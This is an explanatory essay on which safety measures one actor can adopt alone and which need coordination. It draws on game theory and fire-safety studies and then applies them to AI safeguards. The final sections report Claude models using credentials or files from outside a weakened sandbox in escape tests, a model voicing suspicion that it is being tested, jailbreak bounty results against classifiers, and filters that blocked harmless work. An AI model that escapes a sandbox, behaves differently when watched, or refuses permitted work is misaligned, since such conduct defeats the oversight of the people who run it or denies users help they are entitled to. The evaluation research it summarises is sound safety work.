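# Individual and coordinated protections in AI safety

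## What is the difference between a safeguard one actor can install and one that many must share?

Safeguards against serious harm from AI, whether accidental or through misuse, differ in how much they depend on other people. A smoke detector, for example, warns the household that installs it even if nobody else on the street has one. A traffic light protects a driver only if drivers on the crossing road also stop at red. If one motorist obeys the lights and the rest ignore them, that motorist gains almost nothing, because a green light no longer means the junction is clear.

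An actor is anyone who decides whether to adopt a safeguard. An individual protection, such as a smoke alarm, gives most of its benefit to or through a single adopter, whatever others do. The definition includes "or through" because the people who benefit from an AI safeguard are often not the ones who install it. For example, if a company stops its chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, the public is safer from that chatbot even if no other company does the same. A coordinated protection, such as a traffic light, gives little or no benefit, or is too burdensome to keep, unless enough other actors adopt it too.

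### Benefit and cost

To classify a safeguard, it helps to ask whether it works for a lone adopter and whether that adopter would keep using it despite the burden. The smoke alarm meets both conditions, but the traffic light fails the first because it works only if other drivers obey it too.

Some safeguards fail only because of their cost. A haulage firm that caps its drivers' hours, for example, gets rested drivers and fewer crashes whatever its competitors do. But competitors without a cap can promise faster delivery at a lower price, and the firm may eventually have to drop its cap or lose contracts. If every haulier had the same cap, this disadvantage would disappear. The cap is therefore a coordinated protection, even though it prevents crashes when only one firm adopts it.

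A safeguard needs coordination on grounds of cost when the burden on each actor shrinks as others adopt it. A smoke alarm does not meet this condition, because its battery costs the same whether or not the neighbours have alarms, and replacing it puts nobody at a disadvantage to them. Many people still let the battery run down, but forgetting to replace it and being unable to afford a new one are different problems, with different remedies.

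Most safeguards are partly individual and partly shared. In a block of flats, an alarm that wakes one tenant early also helps the family upstairs, because the tenant can call the fire brigade before the fire reaches their floor. Vaccines depend more on what other people do. A measles vaccine protects most people who receive it, even if no one else in town has had it. When nearly everyone has had it, outbreaks die out because too few people are left to infect. This protects newborns too young for the injection and patients whose immune systems cannot respond to it. No family can achieve that extra benefit alone, since it requires high coverage. For safeguards like these, it helps to ask how much of the benefit would remain if everyone else gave them up.

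### Coordination and compulsion

The law may require a safeguard that does not need coordination. Oklahoma, for example, requires smoke alarms in newly built homes, in remodelled homes that need a building permit, and in multi-family buildings with more than four units, but each alarm would work without the rule.

The case for such rules is that people would otherwise buy too few alarms. House fires are rare and easy to put out of mind, and a landlord who would have to pay for an alarm is not the person it protects. Fires also spread, so a household without an alarm puts its neighbours at some risk and has little reason to count that risk when it decides what to buy. This is a spillover, a benefit or harm that one actor's choice brings to others (economists say "externality"). Spillovers can justify a law even when a device works for the person who installs it regardless of whether others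 install one.

Cars led to both kinds of rule. According to the AI company Imbue's website, road deaths in the United States more than tripled between 1915 and 1925, and governments responded over the following decades with driver education, traffic laws and signals. US federal standards did not include seat belts until the 1960s. A seat belt protects its wearer whatever other drivers do, while a traffic signal works only if drivers generally obey it. Most countries now require both by law. People also commonly coordinate without laws, as when they stand on one side of a busy escalator and walk on the other.

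The distinction matters because partial compliance affects the two kinds of safeguard differently. A law requiring smoke alarms does some good for every household that obeys it. If half of all drivers ignored a law on traffic signals, it would do very little good and might harm the drivers who trusted it.

### Free alarms in Oklahoma City and London

An alarm works without the neighbours' help, but someone has to install it and keep a battery in it. Two large programmes that gave away alarms had very different results, and upkeep explains much of the difference.

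*Surveillance and Prevention of Residential-Fire Injuries* (Mallonee, Istre and colleagues, 1996) describes the more famous programme, in Oklahoma City. The team first mapped the city's house-fire injuries that led to a hospital stay or a death between September 1987 and April 1990. Of the 66 injuries, 30 had occurred in one area of 24 square miles that held 16 percent of the population. From firefighters' visits to a random sample of homes there, the team estimated that 11,881 households, about a third, had no alarm. Between May and November 1990, volunteers and community agencies gave out 10,100 alarms door to door, reaching 9,291 homes. Over the next four years, the area's annual injury rate fell by 80 percent, from 15.3 to 3.1 per 100,000 people, while the rate in the rest of the city rose from 3.6 to 3.9.

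Mallonee and colleagues acknowledged that the alarms alone cannot account for a fall of that size. When firefighters checked a sample of the alarms, 51 percent were properly installed and working after one year and 45 percent after four years, by which time residents had taken the batteries out of 19 percent. After one year, the programme had therefore added about 4,700 working alarms, or one for about every seven homes in the area. The number of fires per 1,000 homes also dropped by a quarter, perhaps because of the safety leaflets and publicity that came with the alarms. Fires started by young children playing had caused 47 percent of the area's injuries before the giveaway, but none of the nine fires that injured someone afterwards began that way.

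The drop in injuries may also partly reflect regression to the mean. The team had picked the area because its injury rate was the worst in the city, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back in the next period even if nobody does anything. Mallonee and colleagues thought this effect was minor, since they had nearly three years of earlier data and the drop was both sudden and lasting. Still, the numbers were small, with 30 injuries in the 32 months before the giveaway and 9 in the 48 months after it.

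DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002) ran a better experiment in London, reported in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*. They paired 40 deprived electoral wards in two inner boroughs by level of deprivation, then randomly chose one ward in each pair to get free alarms. Random selection removes the bias that comes from treating only the worst area. Otherwise the programme followed Oklahoma City's closely. It gave 20,050 alarms to about a quarter of households in the selected wards, with batteries, fittings, brochures in several languages and an offer of free installation.

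Over the following two years, the rate of fire injuries in the wards where alarms were distributed was 1.3 times the rate in the other wards (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.9), which is consistent with a modest benefit at most. The interval for hospital admissions and deaths was wider (0.7 to 2.3), and DiGuiseppi and colleagues could not exclude a worthwhile effect on these serious injuries.

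The result was probably disappointing because giving away thousands of alarms hardly changed the share of homes protected by one. Between 12 and 18 months after the giveaway, a researcher who did not know which wards had received alarms inspected a random sample of council homes (public housing). The researcher found installed, working alarms in 16 percent of homes in the giveaway wards and 17 percent in the others. DiGuiseppi and colleagues suggest that some tenants lacked tools or feared their landlord would object, and that cooking smoke in small flats may have set off false alarms until somebody removed the battery.

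So the London trial is evidence about giving alarms away, and it gives no reason to doubt an alarm that works. Household figures fairly consistently link working alarms to lower death rates. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report by the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), found that the death rate per 1,000 reported fires in 2012–2016 was more than twice as high in homes without a working alarm as in homes with one. These homes also differ in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. A later NFPA statement, in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024), gives a 60 percent lower risk of dying in homes with working alarms.

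An individual protection such as a smoke alarm spares its owner from relying on the neighbours, but it still has to work, and getting alarms into homes proved easier than keeping them working. The share of US homes with an alarm rose from 22 percent in 1977 to 96 percent in 2010, according to the NFPA report, but 61 percent of households test their alarms less often than they should, according to Firehouse. *Changes in smoke alarm coverage following two fire department home visiting programs* (2014) estimates that 20 to 50 percent of alarms in homes do not work, often without the residents' knowledge. Programmes that send someone to the house seem to do better. *Community Fire Risk Reduction* (2023) followed a campaign across some 120,000 households in Surrey, Canada, and found that visits by firefighters, who inspected and installed alarms, achieved more than door hangers or information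 packages. That study compared results with the years before the campaign and had no randomised control group, so it is weaker evidence than the London trial, but it is consistent with what the London inspectors saw.

### Developers, deployers, users and governments

In AI, the actors who decide on safeguards are mostly developers, deployers, users and governments. A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also uses the term for organisations that adapt existing models. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to use.

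The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that has a chatbot sort patients' letters is therefore a deployer, while a patient who asks the same chatbot about a rash at home is just a user. A company that trains a model and then has it write the company's own software is both developer and deployer. Governments also use AI, but unlike the other actors, they can require everyone else to adopt a safeguard.

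Many of these safeguards are forms of oversight in the broad sense of watching, checking and being able to correct an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the word more narrowly and separate oversight from control, which the broad sense includes. They define control as technical and operational measures that act before or while a system runs, such as a hard limit on what it may do. Oversight, in their sense, belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, as when an auditor reviews a system's past decisions. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if some control supports it, because an observer who spots a fault must also be able to stop the system.

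Sandboxing, which means restricting what an AI system can directly affect, is a good AI counterpart to the smoke alarm. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, and gives it access to one folder and no internet connection. The agent cannot delete the payroll records in another folder, however carelessly other firms run their agents. The firm loses some convenience but protects its own files, so it has reason to keep the restrictions.

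Competition can make even a sandbox hard for one firm to keep alone. If clients begin to favour firms whose agents work without one and finish sooner, a firm that keeps its sandbox may lose business, like a haulier that caps its drivers' hours when its rivals do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "race to the bottom" for situations in which competition leads actors to cut back their precautions step by step.

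As in London, a safeguard must be maintained to work. A common safeguard in AI is the "human in the loop", a person who must approve a system's actions before it carries them out. Any deployer can appoint one without asking its rivals. But Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person only to tick a box, in a process that leaves no room for that person's judgment. An approver who can't exercise judgment provides almost no protection.

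The clearest AI counterpart to the traffic light is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting development. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up. A developer that slows down alone gains more time to examine its own models. But the dangers Amodei lists include loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and these can come from any developer's model. The blogger dynomight illustrates this in *The second system problem* with a short story in which one person builds a harmless AI, and a sloppy imitator then builds one that kills everyone. The story assumes that a single bad system is enough for catastrophe. If harm instead grows with the number of unsafe systems in use,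 each careful developer still reduces it.

A company gives up more by pacing its development. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, each week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So even if every company believes a slowdown would make AI safer, each may decline to go first.

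## What makes a protection depend on other people's choices?

An AI company may refuse to slow down first because it is willing to slow down but doubts that its rivals would follow, or because it wants to keep going even if every rival stopped. The visible result is the same in both cases, as nobody slows down, but the remedies differ. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to tell the two cases apart.

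Game theory's basic tool is the payoff table, which lists what each actor gains or loses under every combination of choices. An actor's best reply is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every actor is making a best reply to the others, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, and many games have more than one. The numbers in these tables are usually invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

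### Traffic lights

*Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) gives the following payoffs for two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A goes | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

Suppose two drivers, A and B, meet at an intersection. For each driver, crossing safely is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100. There are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, but without a light or a rule, neither driver knows who should wait. If A thinks B will stop with probability s, going is worth an average of s − 100(1 − s) to A, which is above zero only if s is greater than 100/101, or about 99 percent. In the only equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each stops 100 times out of 101. They both wait in about 98 percent of meetings and still crash in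 about one in 10,000.

Now add a light that shows green to one road and red to the other, half the time each way. If each driver expects the other to obey, the one with the green light gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting, and the one with the red light gets 0 by waiting and −100 by going. So each driver does best by obeying as long as the other does, and the average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, which game theorists now call a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes it using a mediator who picks a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. In one of Aumann's examples, such a mediator raises each player's average payoff to 5,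 compared with about 4.7 in the best equilibrium without one.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) lists red and green traffic signals among the cases where people need to follow the same signal but another would work equally well. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis used "convention" for patterns of this kind, which people follow because they expect others to.

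Even with a light, a driver on green needs to be 99 percent sure that the cross traffic will stop. If half of all drivers ignored red lights, going on green would be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5 on average. Police and cameras have some use even where most drivers obey, because a driver who meets a red light at an empty junction can save time by running it, a case the table leaves out.

### Assurance problems

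Somebody has to wait at a crossing, but in an assurance problem everybody wants the same outcome, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will do. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook example by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer in which a protection costs each of two actors 1 and is worth 2 to each, but works only if both pay for it.

| | B adopts | B does not |
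|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let x be A's confidence that B will adopt. Adopting has a cost of 1 whatever B does and a benefit of 2 with probability x, so its average payoff is 2x − 1, compared with 0 for not adopting. A therefore does better by adopting when x is above one half. More generally, a protection with cost c and benefit b is worth adopting when x is greater than c/b. If the cost in the example rose to 1.8, A would need to be more than 90 percent sure that B would adopt.

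Members of larger groups need even more confidence in one another. Suppose that five actors must all adopt a protection before any of them benefits, with the same cost of 1 and benefit of 2. If each of the other four adopts independently with probability x, adopting is worthwhile only if x⁴ is above one half, so x must exceed 84 percent. With twenty actors, x must exceed 96 percent. A group can therefore fail to adopt a protection that every member wants, even if the members think each other fairly reliable.

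Both universal adoption and universal refusal are equilibria here. Schelling describes people stuck in the worse one, each waiting for the others to switch. He adds that communication may be enough to get them out, since nobody has a reason to make the wrong choice once everyone expects the right one. In this table a promise to adopt is also fairly believable, because a non-adopter gets 0 whatever the other does and so would gain nothing by making a false promise.

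### The prisoner's dilemma

Two haulage firms deciding whether to cap their drivers' hours may face a harder problem, because a firm without a cap could take contracts from a rival that has one.

| | B caps hours | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A caps hours | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A does not | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B caps its hours, A earns 3 without a cap and 2 with one. If B has no cap, A earns 1 without a cap and 0 with one. Either way, A earns 1 more without a cap. The same is true of B, so neither firm caps its hours and each earns 1, although each would have earned 2 if both had capped them.

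A has no more reason to cap its hours when it is more confident that B will cap. If A believes with probability x that B will cap, A gets an average of 2x by capping and 3x + (1 − x), or 2x + 1, by not capping. Not capping is better by 1 whatever the value of x. If the firms promise each other to cap their hours, each can still gain by breaking its promise, and trusting its rival's promise gives it no more reason to keep its own.

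A penalty can change this by making a cap the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose a regulator fines any firm without a cap 1.5. If its rival has a cap, a firm without one now earns 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 it would earn with a cap. If its rival has no cap, the firm earns 0 with a cap and −0.5 without one. Schelling's list of remedies includes coercion, enforceable contracts, giving the decision to a central body, and making each person's choice conditional on everybody else's.

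Firms that deal with each other year after year may keep an agreement without an enforcer, because each can punish a breach by withdrawing cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that AI development involves a dilemma of this kind. It notes that the standard results on repeated games require patient players, no final round and actions that everyone can observe.

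A solution does not always require every actor to cooperate. Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many actors and looked for the smallest group whose members would gain by cooperating even if nobody else joined. In one of his examples, a lighthouse costs 12 and is worth 3 to each shipowner. Five owners who split the cost pay 2.4 each, which is less than the light is worth to them, however many others use it for free. They may resent the free riders, but the free riders don't make the light less useful to them.

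If enough ships outside a whaling agreement hunt without limit, the ships inside it lose their catch and save no whales. The agreement's success therefore depends on how many ships stay out. Schelling also imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail only a third of the time, they put out 30 vessels at a time, the other ten owners bring the total to 40, and the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, all of them would have to join to keep it clear.

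### Interdependent security

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies actors who can secure their own operations but may still be harmed by someone else's lapse. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but at the time nearly all airlines loaded bags transferred from other carriers without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and Heathrow without inspection.

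The model has two identical airlines. The direct risk p is the chance that an airline without screening loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane. If the other airline does not screen, q is the chance that a bomb arrives in a bag from that airline. L is the loss if a plane blows up, and c is the cost of screening. Screening eliminates an airline's direct risk but does not reduce the q it faces. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that two bombs do no more damage than one.

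Suppose first that the other airline screens. An airline that does not screen expects to lose pL, and one that does pays c. Screening pays if

c < pL.

Now suppose that the other airline does not screen. Without screening of its own, the airline expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor (1 − p) is there because a transferred bomb adds to the loss only if the airline's own baggage has not already destroyed the plane. With screening, the airline pays c and still expects to lose qL. Screening pays if c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL. Taking qL from both sides leaves

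c < pL(1 − q).

This condition is harder to meet because, in a share q of cases, a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway, and the airline's own screening would not have prevented the loss.

This example uses p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1000 and c = 90. These risks are far too high to be realistic for aviation, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows expected costs, so lower numbers are better.

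| | B screens | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 90, 90 | 290, 100 |
| A does not | 100, 290 | 280, 280 |

If airline B screens, airline A pays 90 with screening and 100 without, so A screens. If B does not screen, A pays 290 with screening and 280 without, so A does not screen. Each airline screens only if the other does, which makes this an assurance problem. Each would be 190 better off if both screened than if neither did, but screening alone costs an airline 10. An airline that is unsure about its partner should screen if it thinks the partner is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

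The structure changes with the price of screening:

| Cost of screening | What each airline does | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Screens whatever the other does | Individual protection |
| 80 to 100 | Screens only if the other does | Assurance problem |
| 100 to 280 | Does not screen, though both would gain if both did | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 280 | Does not screen, and joint screening would not pay either | No case for screening |

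A safeguard's class can change with its cost. If a cheaper scanner brought the cost down from 90 to 75, each airline would buy one without waiting for its partner. If the cost rose to 150, neither airline would buy one, even with a firm assurance that the other would.

The number of actors also matters, but how much depends on how harm spreads. Kunreuther and Heal compare airlines with computers on a shared network. A dangerous bag can end up on only one plane, while a virus can copy itself to every machine. If p and q are both 0.1, L is still 1000 and nobody else has protection, an airline or a computer owner with one neighbour should be willing to spend up to 90 on it. With ten neighbours, the limit is still about 90 for the airline but falls to 35 for the computer owner, and with fifty it falls to about 0.5 for the computer owner.

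Other people's precautions can also make one's own less worthwhile. If everyone else has had a vaccine and the disease can come only from other people, the last person doesn't need it. Kunreuther and Heal therefore expect some people to get the vaccine and others to rely on them. A burglar alarm with a sign outside protects the house that has it but may send the burglar next door. A hidden device can also protect people who don't have one, because thieves can't tell who does. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ayres and Levitt, which found that buyers of Lojack, a concealed tracker for stolen cars, received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society.

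### Hockey helmets and tipping points

Schelling's title refers to ice hockey in 1969, when few players wore helmets. After a stick badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* asked why players didn't wear them. Some blamed vanity, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage or feared that opponents would mock them. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one, but Schelling notes that anyone watching Boston's games on television could see that he hadn't. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves skated without helmets but almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots.

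A helmet protects its wearer whatever other players wear, so its benefit is individual, like that of a smoke alarm. The players' reasons for not wearing one concern its drawbacks, and they point to two different problems. If a helmet makes a player slightly slower, each team gains by playing without helmets whatever its opponents do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Ridicule, however, fades as more players wear helmets, so a player who fears only ridicule will wear one if enough others do.

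A compulsory rule can remove the embarrassment of taking a precaution. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet, because the league requires it.

How much company is enough varies from player to player, and this can produce a tipping point. Suppose that the players' feelings add up as follows:

| Share wearing helmets | Share who would then want to |
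|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% |

If 20 percent of players wear helmets, only 10 percent are comfortable doing so. Some take theirs off, which makes the remaining wearers more conspicuous, and the number falls back towards zero. If 60 percent wear them, 80 percent want to, and the number rises until nearly everyone has one. The tipping point is 40 percent, so a campaign that stopped at 35 percent would have almost no lasting effect, while one that stopped at 45 percent would leave helmet use still spreading.

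Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extended their security model to actors with different costs and risks and found conditions under which investment by some actors leads the rest to invest too. A true prisoner's dilemma has no such tipping point, because each actor does better by not complying, however many others comply.

### Sum, weakest link and best effort

Whether one actor's effort is worthwhile also depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules in 1983, and Varian illustrates them with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the strength of a wall depends on everyone's work, efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, the weakest link determines how safe the city is. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best effort determines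 it (economists usually say "best shot").

Suppose that three builders put in 2, 5 and 8 units of work.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts of 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| The first builder adds 2 | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| The third builder adds 2 | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Extra work adds the same protection under the sum rule whoever does it, but under the weakest-link rule, the third builder's extra work adds no protection until the first builder catches up.

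The temptation to free ride, which means enjoying a protection that others provide, also depends on the rule. In Varian's model, under both the sum and best-effort rules, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and total effort falls short of what would be best for the group. Under the weakest-link rule, an actor who slacks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it does not gain from free riding. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his earlier paper, shows that each actor matches the other's effort up to the most it would want to give, so the least willing actor sets the level for all. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), laboratory subjects came close to the predictions for all three rules when they moved in turn.

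Varian found that adding actors tends to make a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. A larger group is more likely to include someone who can provide safety very easily, and one such person is enough under the sum rule. It is also more likely to include someone who finds safety very hard to provide, and that person determines the outcome under the weakest-link rule. *Redundancy and Reliability* argues that adding backups can also make a system less reliable because the people involved free ride on one another, as when three reviewers of the same document each leave the careful reading to the other two.

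Hirshleifer's best-known example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall, and everyone floods if the sea comes over the lowest section. Brooks objects that a resident could build a wall around his own land. If two people split a square island in half, each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. Enclosing one half takes three sides of wall, because it needs an inland stretch as well. That is 50% more wall than the coast alone needs, but it protects the resident even if his neighbour builds nothing. If the neighbour then walls his own coast, the two have built five sides between them, one more than a joint wall would have needed.

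The objection matters for AI safeguards because whether a protection is only as strong as its weakest link sometimes depends on where people choose to build it. The accounting firm that restricts its AI agent to one folder has, in effect, walled in its own land, although a shared defence might have been cheaper. Many real cases also fall between the pure rules. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that milder forms are common in problems that cross borders. In these forms, the lowest or highest contribution matters most, but the others also count.

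### Five developers, one shared risk

To illustrate how much one developer can achieve alone with invented figures, suppose that five AI developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone, and that a second disaster in the same year would make things no worse. If the risks are independent, so that a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another, the chance of a year without any disaster is 0.98^5, or about 90 percent.

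| | Calculation | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |
| All five halve their risk | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |

A developer that achieves perfect safety, which may be impossible however much it spends, lowers the total risk by 1.8 percentage points, or less than a fifth. If five developers each halve their own risk, they remove nearly half of the total. The developer that acts alone also remains exposed to a risk of 7.8 percent, much like an airline that screens its own bags but loads bags from other airlines without screening them.

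Any one developer can cause the disaster, but with five equal risks the total risk behaves much more like a sum than a weakest-link problem, because each developer's improvement reduces it by about the same amount. It comes closer to a weakest-link problem when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. If one had a 6 percent risk and the other four had 1 percent each, the total would be 9.7 percent, almost the same as before. Making the dangerous developer safe would reduce the total to 3.9 percent, while making one of the others safe would reduce it only to 8.8 percent.

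Independence is a strong assumption, because developers may use the same training methods, buy the same security software or copy one another's mistakes. In the extreme case, all five disasters would come from a single hidden flaw and always happen in the same year. The total risk would be only 2 percent, and it would stay at 2 percent if one developer escaped the flaw. If all five halved the chance of the flaw causing harm, and their disasters still coincided, the total would fall to 1 percent. At the opposite extreme, two disasters never happen in the same year, so the risks add up to 10 percent. Removing one developer's share leaves 8 percent, and halving all five leaves 5 percent. Shared causes lower the total for given individual risks, but they make it harder for one developer to reduce that total alone.

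The sum also leaves out how one developer's choices affect another's risk. A careless developer that takes customers from a careful one may grow, and its risk may rise. Other developers' risks may fall if they adopt a technique that the careful developer publishes.

### Signals, assurance and enforcement

A useful test for choosing a remedy is whether an actor would comply if it were certain that everyone else would. If so, the group needs a way to assure its members that the others will comply. If the actor would rather not comply, the group needs a way to make noncompliance unprofitable.

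Drivers at a crossing need only a signal that everyone can see and understand. In an assurance problem, actors already know which choice would be best for everyone, but they lack evidence that others will make it. Conditional commitments can supply this evidence, since an actor who promises to adopt a protection if the others do takes no risk of adopting it alone. Acting in turn also helps in a weakest-link problem. Varian shows that when actors can see what earlier ones have done, they reach the best of the possible equilibria. Under the sum rule, acting in turn can make things worse, because the first actor may do nothing and leave the work to the next.

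A small financial incentive may also be enough to start cooperation in an assurance problem. In the baggage example with a screening cost of 90, a fine of just over 10 makes screening worthwhile even for an airline whose partner does not screen. Once both airlines screen, the authorities could drop the fine, because each airline would lose by stopping. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes the same point about apartment buildings, where nobody has a reason to remove the sprinklers once every flat has them.

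In a prisoner's dilemma, the pressure to cooperate has to continue even after everyone cooperates. If screening costs 150, a fine must exceed 70 to get the first airline to screen. It must then stay above 50, because an airline could still save 50 by stopping while the other airline screens. Someone also has to check who is complying.

An alternative to fines is to make actors pay for the harm they cause others. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline liable for damage to its partner would screen whenever the cost was below (p + q)L, which is 300 in the example. But liability requires proof of whose bag carried the bomb, which took many months of forensic work in the Lockerbie case. Varian adds that the right form of liability depends on how efforts combine. Under the sum rule, only the actor who could have prevented the failure most cheaply needs to be liable. Under the weakest-link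 rule, a court needs to set a standard of care for everyone and hold those who fall below it liable.

A group can sometimes keep the risk out instead. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have told its members to refuse transferred bags from any carrier that did not screen. Members would then have been safe from outsiders' bags, and the outsiders would have had a reason to join. This works only where members can block the route by which the danger reaches them. A careful AI developer cannot block a pandemic that began with someone else's model.

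## Which AI safeguards can one company or user put in place alone?

A developer can adopt any of six common safeguards without coordinating with its competitors. Each makes a disaster less likely to begin with the developer's own model.

| Safeguard | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | The developer, and users whose harmless requests it refuses | Potential victims of misuse |
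| Filters on requests and answers | The developer, and users whose harmless requests they block | Potential victims of misuse |
| Sandboxes | Whoever runs the model | The same organisation, and outsiders whose systems the model might reach |
| Monitoring of a company's own agents | The company | The company, and outsiders its agents might harm |
| Protection of model weights against theft | The developer | The developer, and potential victims of a thief |
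| Limits on what an agent may do without approval | The deployer, in staff time and delays | The deployer and its customers |

### Refusals and filters

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which would help a criminal. Developers therefore train it further, rewarding it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It is hard to teach a model to tell the two apart. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 5 on coding requests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

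People also get past this training with specially worded requests, known as jailbreaks. As a second barrier, many developers add filters, also called classifiers. These are separate programs that check the user's requests and the model's answers, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several filter designs at Anthropic. Their older design had one filter for requests and another for answers. Since an answer can seem harmless when checked without its question, they replaced the pair with a single filter that checks both together. They then offered bounties to testers who could find one jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed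 as an unprotected model's answer.

Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but luck could explain much of the difference, because at the old rate testers would have found only about four failures in 226,000 attempts.

The new filter also needed about 50 percent more computing power than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a check in front that needs very little computing power, because it uses signals the model already produces while it writes. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding filter. This two-stage system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single filter. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. Testers spent more than 1,700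 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the filter stops most attackers, though a determined expert might still succeed. Experts outside the bounty programme did break an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Safety filters can keep users from getting help with harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the filters on its model Claude Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests in order to keep a wider safety margin. The next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards equally robust. Developers have a commercial reason to make such improvements, because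 frustrated users can switch providers.

### Sandboxes and monitoring

Whoever runs an AI agent has to provide its sandbox, which is usually an isolated computer, often a simulated one in a data centre. For risky tests, the developer also cuts the sandbox off from the internet.

Developers also test whether their models try to get out. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside the sandbox:

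| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is large, but even the lowest rate means more than 50 escapes in a test of this size. The percentages also don't measure how often a model would leave a sound sandbox during ordinary work. Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A company would be unwise to relax its sandbox because its newest model seems less likely to leave.

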